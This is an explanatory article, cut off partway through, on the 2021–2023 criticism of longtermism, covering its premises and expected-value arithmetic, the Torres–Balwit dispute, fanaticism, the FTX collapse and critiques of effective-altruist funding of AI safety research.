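# The backlash against longtermism, 2021 to 2023: from "Against Longtermism" to TESCREAL

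## What longtermism is and how the dispute over it unfolded

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017 for a set of ideas that had no settled name. It first took hold in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with limited money and time. For several years, few people outside that movement, a handful of universities and Silicon Valley had heard of it. Between 2021 and 2023, critics publicly attacked it. They charged that longtermism could justify harming people alive now, that a few rich donors had steered research on artificial intelligence (AI) toward their own concerns, and that longtermism belonged to a larger ideology, which two of the critics named TESCREAL.

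### The three premises

*Longtermism*, an introduction by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's own charities, gives three premises: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people today can affect how good or bad the future is.

The first premise is that a person's wellbeing is no less important merely because it comes later. Economists often give later wellbeing less weight by applying a yearly discount, called a rate of pure time preference, and even a small rate leaves the far future counting for almost nothing. In the 2019 draft of their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves imagine a population that stays the same size for ever, at a constant level of wellbeing, and discount that wellbeing by 1 percent a year. Everything after the first hundred years then makes up only about 37 percent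 of the total. (The draft gives this as a third of the first century's wellbeing, which looks like a slip for a third of the total.) At the same rate, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill set the rate at zero and call this fairly uncontroversial, though in a survey they cite, only 38 percent of experts on discounting favoured a rate at or near zero. The premise still allows people to favour their own children or fellow citizens.

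For the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a range of estimates in the later version of *The case for strong longtermism*. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a mammal species might, with ten billion lives in each century, then 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) people are still to come. If humanity settles the solar system, the figure rises to 10²⁷. If it spreads across the Milky Way and conscious digital minds prove possible, the figure rises to 10⁴⁵.

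No one knows which of these futures is most likely, so the two philosophers work with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When the outcomes differ this much in size, the largest scenario to which one gives any credence tends to determine the total, and how one divides the remaining probability among the smaller ones hardly matters. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. If someone who had assumed ten billion people a century for a million years now grants a 1 percent chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years, the expected number rises about a hundredfold. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

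The third premise is harder to support with arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the far-future effects of an action are usually harder to predict than its near-term effects. They therefore look for conditions that persist once the world has entered them, of which extinction is the clearest example. This is why longtermists give importance to existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2002 for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, but a disaster from which civilisation recovered would not, however many people it killed. People who are not longtermists can also want to reduce existential risk, because if extinction is likely enough this century, the interests of people now alive are sufficient reason to prevent it.

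### Strong longtermism and ordinary concern for future generations

Many people who have never heard of longtermism care about those who will live after them. Nuclear waste illustrates how their concern differs from longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list it, with climate change, as an exception to the general neglect of effects hundreds or thousands of years away. If a government must bury spent reactor fuel that could still harm people in 5,000 years, ordinary concern for future generations gives it a reason to pay for a deeper site, so that the waste does not poison whoever lives there then. That reason depends on people living there, because otherwise the waste harms nobody and the government has done no wrong.

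A longtermist accepts that reason and adds that effects on this timescale should be among the government's main priorities. The further claim that the government should try to ensure that as many happy people as possible exist in 5,000 years comes from total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, so that adding happy people makes the world better. Many longtermists find this theory attractive, though the definition of longtermism does not include it. It makes their case much stronger, because the loss from extinction would then include every happy life that might have followed, as well as the lives of those it killed.

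The critic Émile P. Torres similarly distinguishes long-term thinking from longtermism in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres agrees that people matter equally whenever they live, and that present generations should make sacrifices for later ones. But Torres rejects the further aim of filling the cosmos with as much value as possible, which Torres considers central to longtermism.

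Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in evaluating our actions, and that near-term effects are little more than tie-breakers. The word "tie-breakers" comes from Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft, where they wrote that one can often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the first hundred or even thousand years. Their 2021 version is more exact and covers the most important decisions that people face today. They claim that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts "a surprisingly long time" from the decision, say a hundred years.

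A short calculation in the 2019 draft shows why they find this plausible. Let *t* be the length of the near future and *T* the whole period under consideration. Let ΔS be the average difference per year that choosing one action over another makes in the near future, and ΔL the average difference per year afterwards. The difference in expected value between the two actions is then

*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

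A 1 percent chance that civilisation lasts a billion years gives an expected duration of at least ten million years. If *t* is a hundred years, that is 100,000 times *t*, so the second term outweighs the first once ΔL exceeds about one hundred-thousandth of ΔS. The formula doesn't establish that any available action has so lasting an effect. Greaves and MacAskill argue for that separately, mainly from existential risk.

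In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill compared spending on the far future with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near future, and argue that the best spending on the far future does many times more. They use total utilitarianism in their calculations for convenience, but maintain that the conclusion holds without it.

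In the nuclear waste example, a government following strong longtermism would first compare the deeper site with whatever else the money could do for people living more than a century from now. Benefits to today's patients or taxpayers would decide the matter only if the options were about equally good for the far future.

MacAskill's first definition of "longtermism", in 2017, was close to what he now calls strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" for a milder view, partly because he expected the public to find it attractive and to resist the strong view. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) still use the milder definition almost word for word in *Essays on Longtermism*. Critics have mostly targeted the strong view and Bostrom's writings.

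### How effective altruism came to AI

MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, founded effective altruism around 2010. As Crary (2023) recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, it first concentrated on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. Its members drew on an argument the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made in the early 1970s, that anyone who would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also give up money to save a child on the other side of the world. According to Torres in an interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (Current Affairs, 2023), some effective altruists then read a 2003 paper in which Bostrom calculated how many people the future might hold, and reasoned that if distance in space makes no moral difference, neither does distance in time, so whoever wants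 to help the most people should look to the far future. AI became a concern as effective altruists ranked existential risks. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. The fear was about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do if its goals conflicted with human ones. Definitions of AGI differ, but it roughly means a system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Effective altruist donors therefore began to fund AI safety, which is research to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Work on poverty continued, and Torres grants that a number of longtermists still give to it.

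### The people in the dispute

Bostrom is the earliest source of the ideas and the critics' most frequent target. He supplied the term "existential risk" and argued in that 2003 paper that total utilitarians should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord later worked. Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions in his 2013 doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Critics came to use one of its passages, on saving lives in rich and poor countries, as a main piece of evidence. Beckstead later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in funding for Bostrom's institute.

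Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and later introduced general readers to existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). Greaves did the technical philosophy. She was founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from 2017 to 2022, according to an author note at The Portobello Bookshop, and she and MacAskill wrote and revised their paper during those years. MacAskill named the view and then became its main public advocate.

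Torres, who uses "they" and signed the 2021 essays as Phil Torres, was a longtermist before becoming a critic. They grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family that often talked about the Rapture, and trace their interest in the end of the world to that childhood. They write in *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (Truthdig) that nearly all their academic research over roughly a decade went into promoting longtermism. They spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute and spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2017 they published an introduction to existential risks, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*. Torres is referring to this book when they write in *Against longtermism* as "a former longtermist" who had defended the general idea at length.

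Torres also described the break in Truthdig. Their first doubts came in 2018, from a book by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who was broadly sympathetic to longtermism but uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's calculations literally. A few days before Christmas 2019, Torres wrote on social media that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe. They then wrote a short book against it, and Belfield replied in March 2021, months before the magazine essays appeared. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were valid, but argued that they did not apply to the newer formulations by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill.

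Timnit Gebru, who had never been a longtermist, is a computer scientist who works in AI ethics, the study of harms from AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, the exploitation of labour and the concentration of power. She co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do such research outside the large technology companies. She quarrelled with effective altruism over money and influence in her own field, and her criticism merged with Torres's philosophical one only after both had been under way for some time.

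### The sequence of events

- July 2021: the American magazine Current Affairs published Torres's essay against longtermism and the idea of existential risk.
- 19 October 2021: the online magazine Aeon published a longer essay in which Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".
- August 2022: MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers, amid wide and often favourable press coverage.
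- November 2022: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the fortune of its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors.
- 30 November 2022: Wired published an article by Gebru against effective altruism's influence on AI research.
- Early 2023: Torres and Gebru brought the acronym TESCREAL into public use, for seven movements that they regard as a single ideology.
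- April 2024: the journal First Monday published their paper on it, "The TESCREAL bundle".

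## The argument that longtermism could justify harm to people alive today

Torres made this charge in both of the 2021 essays, the one in Current Affairs and the longer one in Aeon. Neither essay sets it out formally, but it has four steps:

1. Humanity has a potential whose loss would be vastly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.
2. Creating a happy person does as much good as saving one.
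3. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can therefore outweigh a great many present lives.
4. Powerful people may act on this reasoning, and so neglect climate change and the poor, or excuse violence.

Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, published a long reply to both essays, mainly accusing Torres of selective quotation. Torres answered the first half point by point and remarked that Balwit was defending her own employer.

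### The loss of humanity's potential

Torres takes the idea of "potential" from Bostrom and Ord and understands it as settling the universe and filling it with happy conscious beings, most of them in computer simulations. Compared with that future, past disasters look small. Bostrom called even the worst of them, including the world wars and the Black Death, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He described a collapse of global civilisation as a small misstep for mankind, and called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

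Balwit quoted the parts of Bostrom's writing that Torres had left out. Bostrom's sentence about priorities begins "For standard utilitarians", so he was working out the implications of a moral theory that, according to Balwit, he doesn't hold. Right after the phrase "small misstep", he writes of extinction and the collapse of civilisation that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replied that they were criticising the view Bostrom had stated, whatever he privately believed, and that the words "unimaginably bad" play no role in his theory.

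Without the omitted words, a reader of the essays could easily suppose that every longtermist accepts Bostrom's ranking. The omission matters less for judging the theory, because a total utilitarian does have to accept the ranking, and a remark about attitudes gives no guidance on how to divide a budget.

Torres's rejoinder also attacked the definition of existential risk for putting a nuclear war that starves nine billion people in the same class as a future in which humanity lives well, at about today's level of technology, for another 800 million years. Balwit thinks longtermists have a milder aim, which is mostly to leave the choice to later generations. On her account, the second future would be a catastrophe only if humanity could never move beyond it.

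### Creating people and saving people

Step 1 depends on step 2. Longtermists think the loss of the happy people who would never exist is far larger than eight billion deaths. That loss counts in full only if creating a life is worth as much as saving one, as total utilitarianism implies.

Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth is sterile. Would-be parents would grieve, but she thinks it would also be bad that nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres disagrees, pointing out that nobody mourns "Jack", an imagined person who might have been born two decades ago but wasn't. Torres also adapts the trolley problem so that the main track is empty, but if the trolley stays on it, five possible people will, for some reason, never be born. Torres argues that a total utilitarian should divert the trolley, even though this would kill a person standing on the side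 track.

Balwit denies that longtermism needs this theory, and says that neither she nor Bostrom is a utilitarian. That fairly answers anyone who equates longtermism with the theory, but it doesn't settle how much of the case would still hold without step 2. The arithmetic in step 3 makes this clearer.

### Tiny probabilities and the bombing of Germany

Torres quotes a sum from Greaves and MacAskill. Suppose 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and some action lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

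10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶,

or a million lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper derives the 10¹⁴ from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. Torres pictures the two philosophers in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people and the other makes this minute change in the odds, and on their reasoning they would have to flip a coin. Without step 2 there would be no contest, because if only the eight billion people now alive count, the second button saves 80 of them.

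So far nobody has killed anyone on longtermist grounds, but in Aeon Torres quoted a hypothetical case from Olle Häggström, whose book had given Torres their first doubts. The head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic, somewhere in Germany, is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's argument to heart might kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

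If only the eight billion people alive today count, the attack saves 8,000 lives in expectation and kills over 80 million. If 10¹⁴ future lives also count, it saves about 100 million in expectation (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶), and the calculation favours bombing.

This sum assumes that the attack creates no risk of its own. The margin is about 20 million lives, so it would disappear if the bombing raised the chance of extinction by two in ten million, perhaps by starting a wider nuclear war. With larger estimates of the number of future lives, the deaths in Germany hardly affect the result, which depends on whether the attack removes more risk of extinction than it adds. A nuclear assault on a large European country would very probably raise that risk by more than one in a million. A president who calculated properly would therefore spare Germany, but almost entirely because of the added risk of extinction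 rather than the deaths of Germans.

Most longtermists would give a more direct reason: one may not kill innocent people even to bring about a better outcome. MacAskill accepts such limits. He and Greaves argue that people ought to put the far future first, but only in decisions where doing so would violate no serious moral constraint. Balwit adds that someone who isn't sure which moral theory is true should avoid extreme acts that most theories condemn. She also says that Häggström, who supports longtermism, resents how Torres used his example.

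These limits apply more to killing people than to letting them die. In *The New Moral Mathematics* (Boston Review, 2022), the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya calculates that if eight trillion future lives are at stake, reducing extinction risk by one in a million saves eight million lives in expectation. He writes that a utilitarian should choose that reduction over saving a million people today, and should even kill the million if that were the only way to achieve it. He adds that effective altruists need not go so far, because their altruism respects rights. But someone who respects rights can still press the second of Torres's buttons and leave the million to die.

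### Climate change, poverty and violence

Step 4 is a prediction about people, and Torres began arguing for it with the example of climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to Bostrom's institute, had told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would be an existential risk only in a runaway scenario. Balwit replied that Tallinn was making a factual judgement about whether warming could permanently end civilisation, which doesn't show indifference to the harm it will do. In the rejoinder, Torres tentatively agreed that climate change probably isn't an existential risk in Bostrom's sense and denied ever claiming that longtermists don't care about it at all, but objected to a theory that ranks it so low. Crary likewise calls the emphasis on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging".

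Balwit defends the ranking by asking where the next dollar would do the most good. By her figures, philanthropists gave between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. She thinks almost all longtermists would want society to spend more on the climate than it does. Her argument is a good defence of a small group of donors, but a weaker answer to Torres's worry about political leaders, who divide up whole budgets.

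MacAskill reopened the factual side of the dispute in *What We Owe the Future* by suggesting that humanity could survive fifteen degrees of warming. *Population ethics* quotes Setiya's objection that at six degrees the oceans would lose their oxygen and most marine life would die, making it unclear how people could survive even that much warming.

Torres's argument about poverty relied on a passage in Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead wrote that people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive, so it now seemed to him "substantially more important" to save a life there than in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres thought this supported white supremacy. Balwit pointed out that the passage takes up a few sentences of a 198-page thesis, and that Beckstead values all lives equally in themselves. Other things are also not equal, because a donation saves more lives in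 a poor country. Beckstead joined Giving What We Can when it dealt only with global poverty, and as a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year he gave thousands of dollars to projects against poverty. Torres welcomed the donations but said their criticism was of the idea. They argued that a theory that favours the rich in principle is wrong even if the lower cost of saving lives in poor countries reverses its advice.

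Balwit's defence shows that Beckstead was not expressing contempt for the poor, but it makes their claim to aid depend on how cheaply donors can help them. The usual longtermist position is milder than Beckstead's passage. Greaves said in a 2020 interview that giving to the global poor has a clear place, but that "something else may be better still".

Torres cited Bostrom's view that pre-emptive force and worldwide surveillance should remain options. Balwit replied that longtermists are unusually careful and have written at length against doing harm for good ends, but she left open whether longtermism is more prone to abuse than other philosophies. Apart from reports that the movement put pressure on critics, Torres gave no example of longtermists doing such harm. Some critics later suggested Bankman-Fried as an example.

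### Whether longtermism defeats itself

In the Aeon essay, Torres also argued that longtermists want ever more advanced technology to fulfil humanity's potential, even though they consider such technology the main source of existential risk. Torres concluded that this technology is far more likely to destroy humanity than to save it from some natural disaster in the distant future.

Balwit agreed about the source of the risk. But she wrote that longtermists can't halt technology by themselves, so they try to steer it, for instance by having defences developed before the weapons they guard against. Longtermism also gives people a reason to reject any policy that would make the long-term future worse. That answers the charge that longtermism is self-defeating, since a mistake about how to improve the long-term future doesn't show that the goal is wrong.

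Torres's argument is stronger as an objection to gambling with people's lives. Suppose humanity could stay safely at today's level of technology for 800 million years, with ten billion lives a century, or 8 × 10¹⁶ lives in total. Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate, for a galaxy with digital minds, is 10⁴⁵ lives. A total utilitarian who simply multiplies the number of lives by their probability would give up the safe future for a one-in-10²⁸ chance of the larger one, risking the lives of everyone alive today.

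In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that a long stagnation would be dangerous because humanity already has nuclear weapons and can engineer pathogens, but has no good defence against either. In *Book Review* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts this reasoning only if we speed up just the safe technologies, which he thinks nobody can ever be sure of doing. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* was harsher, and read the book as a demand for growth "even at great cost".

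### What We Owe the Future and the value of new people

The book defends only the milder longtermism, and MacAskill says he isn't asking readers to sacrifice the present. He concedes that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve our century would have had little idea what to do, so he recommends steps that look good in most futures, such as preventing wars and preparing for pandemics. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, focuses on this milder version and objects that it still treats value as something to maximise.

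MacAskill calls his premises simple and uncontroversial. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Michael Plant (2023) disputes this about one of them, that future people count. A person on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, but nearly everyone in the far future will exist only if we act in certain ways. Many philosophers accept what MacAskill calls the intuition of neutrality, that we have reason to make people happy but none to make happy people. MacAskill addresses this problem only in the eighth chapter of his book, where he comes close to total utilitarianism, except that he thinks a life must be slightly better than neutral for adding it to be good.

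One of his arguments against neutrality starts with a child whose illness is just bad enough that having the child is neither better nor worse than having none. Having a healthy child would be better than having this one, so it must also be better than having none. Setiya rejects this inference, arguing that two options can be on a par without being exactly equal, so a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. For example, a job in medicine and a job in law might be on a par, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice.

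Setiya also thinks, according to City Journal, that an event killing 99 percent of humanity would be almost as bad as extinction. "Once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing," he writes, but he adds that it doesn't follow that their coming to exist improved the world. City Journal's reviewer asks how adding something good, and nothing bad, could fail to be an improvement. Anyone who accepts neutrality would say the reviewer is assuming the point at issue. In a talk at Long Now Boston in December 2022, Setiya granted that longtermism draws attention to long-term responsibilities, but said it gives too much weight to hypothetical sums of future goods and too little to present harms.

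Both sides appeal to the fact that small changes today alter who will be born later. Plant infers that we cannot make the lives of far-future people go better, because a policy that improves the future replaces one person, Angela, with another, Bob, who would otherwise never have existed. In *What We Owe to the Future*, William MacAskill instead argues that we clearly can make the future better, and that since doing so brings happier people into existence rather than helping particular people, their happiness must count.

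Alexander objects that this reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If five billion people have a happiness of 100, adding five billion more at 80 on another planet, at no cost to the first group, seems fine. So does then leveling everyone to 95, which raises the average from 90. But repeated often enough, such steps end with a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. MacAskill and 28 others signed a statement that leading to this conclusion isn't a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander would rather stay with the first five billion, even if he can't produce axioms that justify that choice. *Utilitarianism* (2026) makes a related historical argument that the classical utilitarians counted the present population and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people.

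One could also take the middle position that we have some reason to create happy people but a stronger reason to help those who exist or will exist whatever we do. This means giving up the equality in step 2, but with 10¹⁴ possible future people, even heavily discounted reasons to create each of them can add up to a great deal.

Alexander still supports much of what longtermists do, because a pandemic, a nuclear war or a hostile AI might kill people alive today. This reasoning is enough to support large reductions in risk, but the case for very small ones depends on counting people not yet born. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now living, while Greaves and MacAskill's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save only the 80 mentioned earlier.

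### Fanaticism

Reviewers also attacked step 3. Plant doubts that anyone can steer the far future. The best historical example in the book is the abolition of slavery, and even if the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, that is a short time compared with a million years. Plant calls longtermism "altruism for megalomaniacs". Alexander, more charitably, thinks MacAskill has in mind something like a 1 percent chance of affecting the future rather than a 0.000001 percent chance. If so, MacAskill is asking only for ordinary prudence.

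The size of the future is also uncertain. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 percent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. That is 10¹¹ lives, so a 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk would save 1,000 of them instead of a million. A longtermist can answer that a 0.1 percent chance of lasting safety is enough to bring the expected number of lives back to 10¹⁴. But the argument then depends on a small chance of an enormous future. Decision theorists use the term fanaticism for letting a tiny probability of a huge payoff outweigh any certain but modest good.

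Some philosophers defend fanaticism, and their argument is hard to dismiss. Most people would give up a certainty of saving a million lives for a 99 percent chance of saving ten million. They should then accept a slightly lower chance of saving a hundred million, and so on. After about 1,830 such steps, the chance is about one in a hundred million. Anyone who refuses that last gamble must refuse one of the steps, and so must hold that a 1 percent fall in the chance of success outweighs a tenfold increase in the lives saved.

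Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. Their paper reappeared in the 2025 volume that Greaves co-edited. By then, other philosophers had tested strong longtermism against different theories of risk and of moral claims. One of them, Richard Pettigrew, argued in 2024 that for someone sufficiently risk-averse, similar reasoning can favour hastening extinction, because a long future might also contain immense suffering.

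In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Karri Heikkinen (2022) disputes the claim that strong longtermism fits plausible theories outside utilitarianism. Under anti-aggregative theories, many small claims cannot add up to outweigh a large one. In Torres's example with the buttons, each future person gains a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of existing, while each of the million would otherwise certainly die. Compared person by person, each of the million has the stronger claim, however many people the future holds. A strict version of the same rule has awkward results for people alive today. It implies that a government should save one identified patient rather than spare each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death with a vaccine, even though the vaccine would save about a hundred lives.

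## The FTX collapse and the objection to effective altruist funding of AI safety

Torres and Balwit gave very different impressions of how much money was involved. In Aeon, Torres wrote that effective altruism had $46 billion in committed funding. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit compared the $200 million a year spent on longtermist causes with the roughly $60 billion the world spends on ice cream. Both figures can be right, because Torres counted everything donors had promised to the movement, including money for malaria and farm animals, while Balwit counted one year's spending on longtermist work. Balwit also mentioned that philanthropists interested in longtermism had committed about $20 billion, enough to last a century at $200 million a year. A few donors could therefore have multiplied the spending whenever they liked.

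### What FTX gave

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded on its own account. In February 2022 FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million went to 76 projects on AI, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe and $34 million for effective altruism itself. That $132 million was less than 1 percent of Bankman-Fried's supposed wealth at the time, according to *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022).

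FTX put far more money into AI outside the fund. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. About 94 percent of that, $500 million, was an investment in Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff that builds large language models. Independent safety research received only a small part of the rest.

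FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that it couldn't pay. It had let Alameda use their money, and more than $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The Future Fund's team resigned in the week of the bankruptcy. They wrote that they could no longer process grants, in a letter quoted in the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*. Some researchers lost funding they had counted on, and many who had received grants after mid-August had to return the money.

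The collapse left AI safety dependent on even fewer donors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the field about $46 million, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million. New grantmakers appeared, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the combined commitments of four of them at under $10 million for the year, and it was unclear how much of that was additional money.

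### From the fraud to the philosophy

Torres had warned in 2021 that people might excuse present harm for the sake of a vast future good, and some commentators thought Bankman-Fried had now done so. *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who wondered whether he had thought his planned donations justified the risk to customers' savings. It also quotes the columnist Ross Douthat, who described, without endorsing, the view that the movement's utilitarianism will always end up justifying wicked means. Blaming the philosophy in this way requires showing that Bankman-Fried acted on it, and that it recommends what he did or at least doesn't rule it out.

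Sam Bankman-Fried's stated attitude to risk is the best evidence that he acted on expected-value reasoning. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary gamble with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried, with some caveats, was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by about 22 percent, while the chance that anything survives has fallen to about 1 in 840. Repeating the gamble for long enough is fanaticism, and someone willing to do that might well gamble with other people's deposits.

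But a careful calculation of expected value would also have included the customers' losses, the chance of being caught and the damage to every cause Bankman-Fried supported. He gave away little compared with what went missing. Prosecutors said that billions of dollars of customers' money had paid for Alameda's trading, his own investments, political donations and charity. After the collapse, a Vox journalist asked him whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he said a lot of it was. His motives remain unclear, so the first half of the inference is uncertain.

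MacAskill influenced Bankman-Fried's career. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, the two met in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a high-paying job in finance and giving the money away. Effective altruists call this earning to give. Alameda, founded in 2017, recruited effective altruists and planned to donate half its profits. The currency trader Luke Ding invested $6 million in it, and Tallinn lent it cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

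In *A personal statement on FTX*, posted in November 2022, MacAskill wrote that anyone who had misused customers' money had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He pointed to passages against such conduct in his own book, in Ord's *The Precipice* and in the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles. These passages are good evidence against the claim that the movement taught its members to commit fraud for a good cause. They are less reassuring about people who learn to calculate consequences but ignore the warnings. MacAskill partly conceded this, writing that he had thought worries about harmful misuse of the movement's ideas were speculative and unlikely, and that he "was probably wrong".

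Reports of earlier warnings are more damaging to the movement's leaders. In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried with a document accusing him of negligence and dishonesty, and offered to buy him out. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. TIME reports that his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky that he was untrustworthy. One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". In 2022 MacAskill still vouched for him to Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter.

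None of those who gave the warnings had described a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale. A former Alameda employee, replying in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, pointed out that those who left in 2018 did so before FTX existed, so they couldn't have known first-hand how it treated customers' deposits. That excuses the leaders for failing to predict the fraud, but they had been told enough to be wary of giving Bankman-Fried such a prominent place in the movement. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* similarly argued that the leaders couldn't have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings.

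The FTX collapse is weak evidence against longtermism as a moral view, but much better evidence that a movement can misjudge a donor it depends on. Earning to give appeals equally to someone who wants to buy bednets, and what happened at FTX did not depend on any view about the value of future people.

### "Democratising Risk" and the fear of losing funding

Almost a year before the collapse, Carla Zoe Cremer, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had made a related complaint about scholarship in "Democratising Risk" (December 2021). They argued that research on existential risk was dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combined total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves far beyond present limits. Few people held these views,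 yet those who did were deciding which risks to study and which to accept on everyone's behalf. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

Cremer and Kemp also said that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, they said, mostly out of fear that criticism of central figures would lead to the loss of grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. They didn't know whether this fear was justified. They wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, make funding decisions transparent and protect whistle-blowers.

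MacAskill replied that their account pained him and offered to find money for critical work. Another effective altruist, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, found the fear of retaliation implausible. The foundation had kept funding Bostrom's institute and had no recorded grants to the Cambridge centre to withdraw. This person wrote that years of looking for a clear case of retaliation had turned up none.

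Cremer agreed that Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well, but said that people who controlled junior researchers' jobs and grants believed otherwise and acted on that belief. Outsiders cannot check this because she and Kemp withheld the names of those involved. If their account is right, a donor can narrow a field without punishing anyone, because researchers have few other places to apply for money.

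### Gebru's case against the funding

Gebru extended the complaint from existential risk to AI research as a whole. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she argued that research priorities follow funding and that a few billionaires had used their money to set the agenda. Effective altruists ran courses on AI safety at Stanford, paid for recruitment on other campuses and told graduates that technical safety research was the best career they could choose. The Future Fund sponsored a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and the workshop advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru had never seen prizes that large in any academic discipline.

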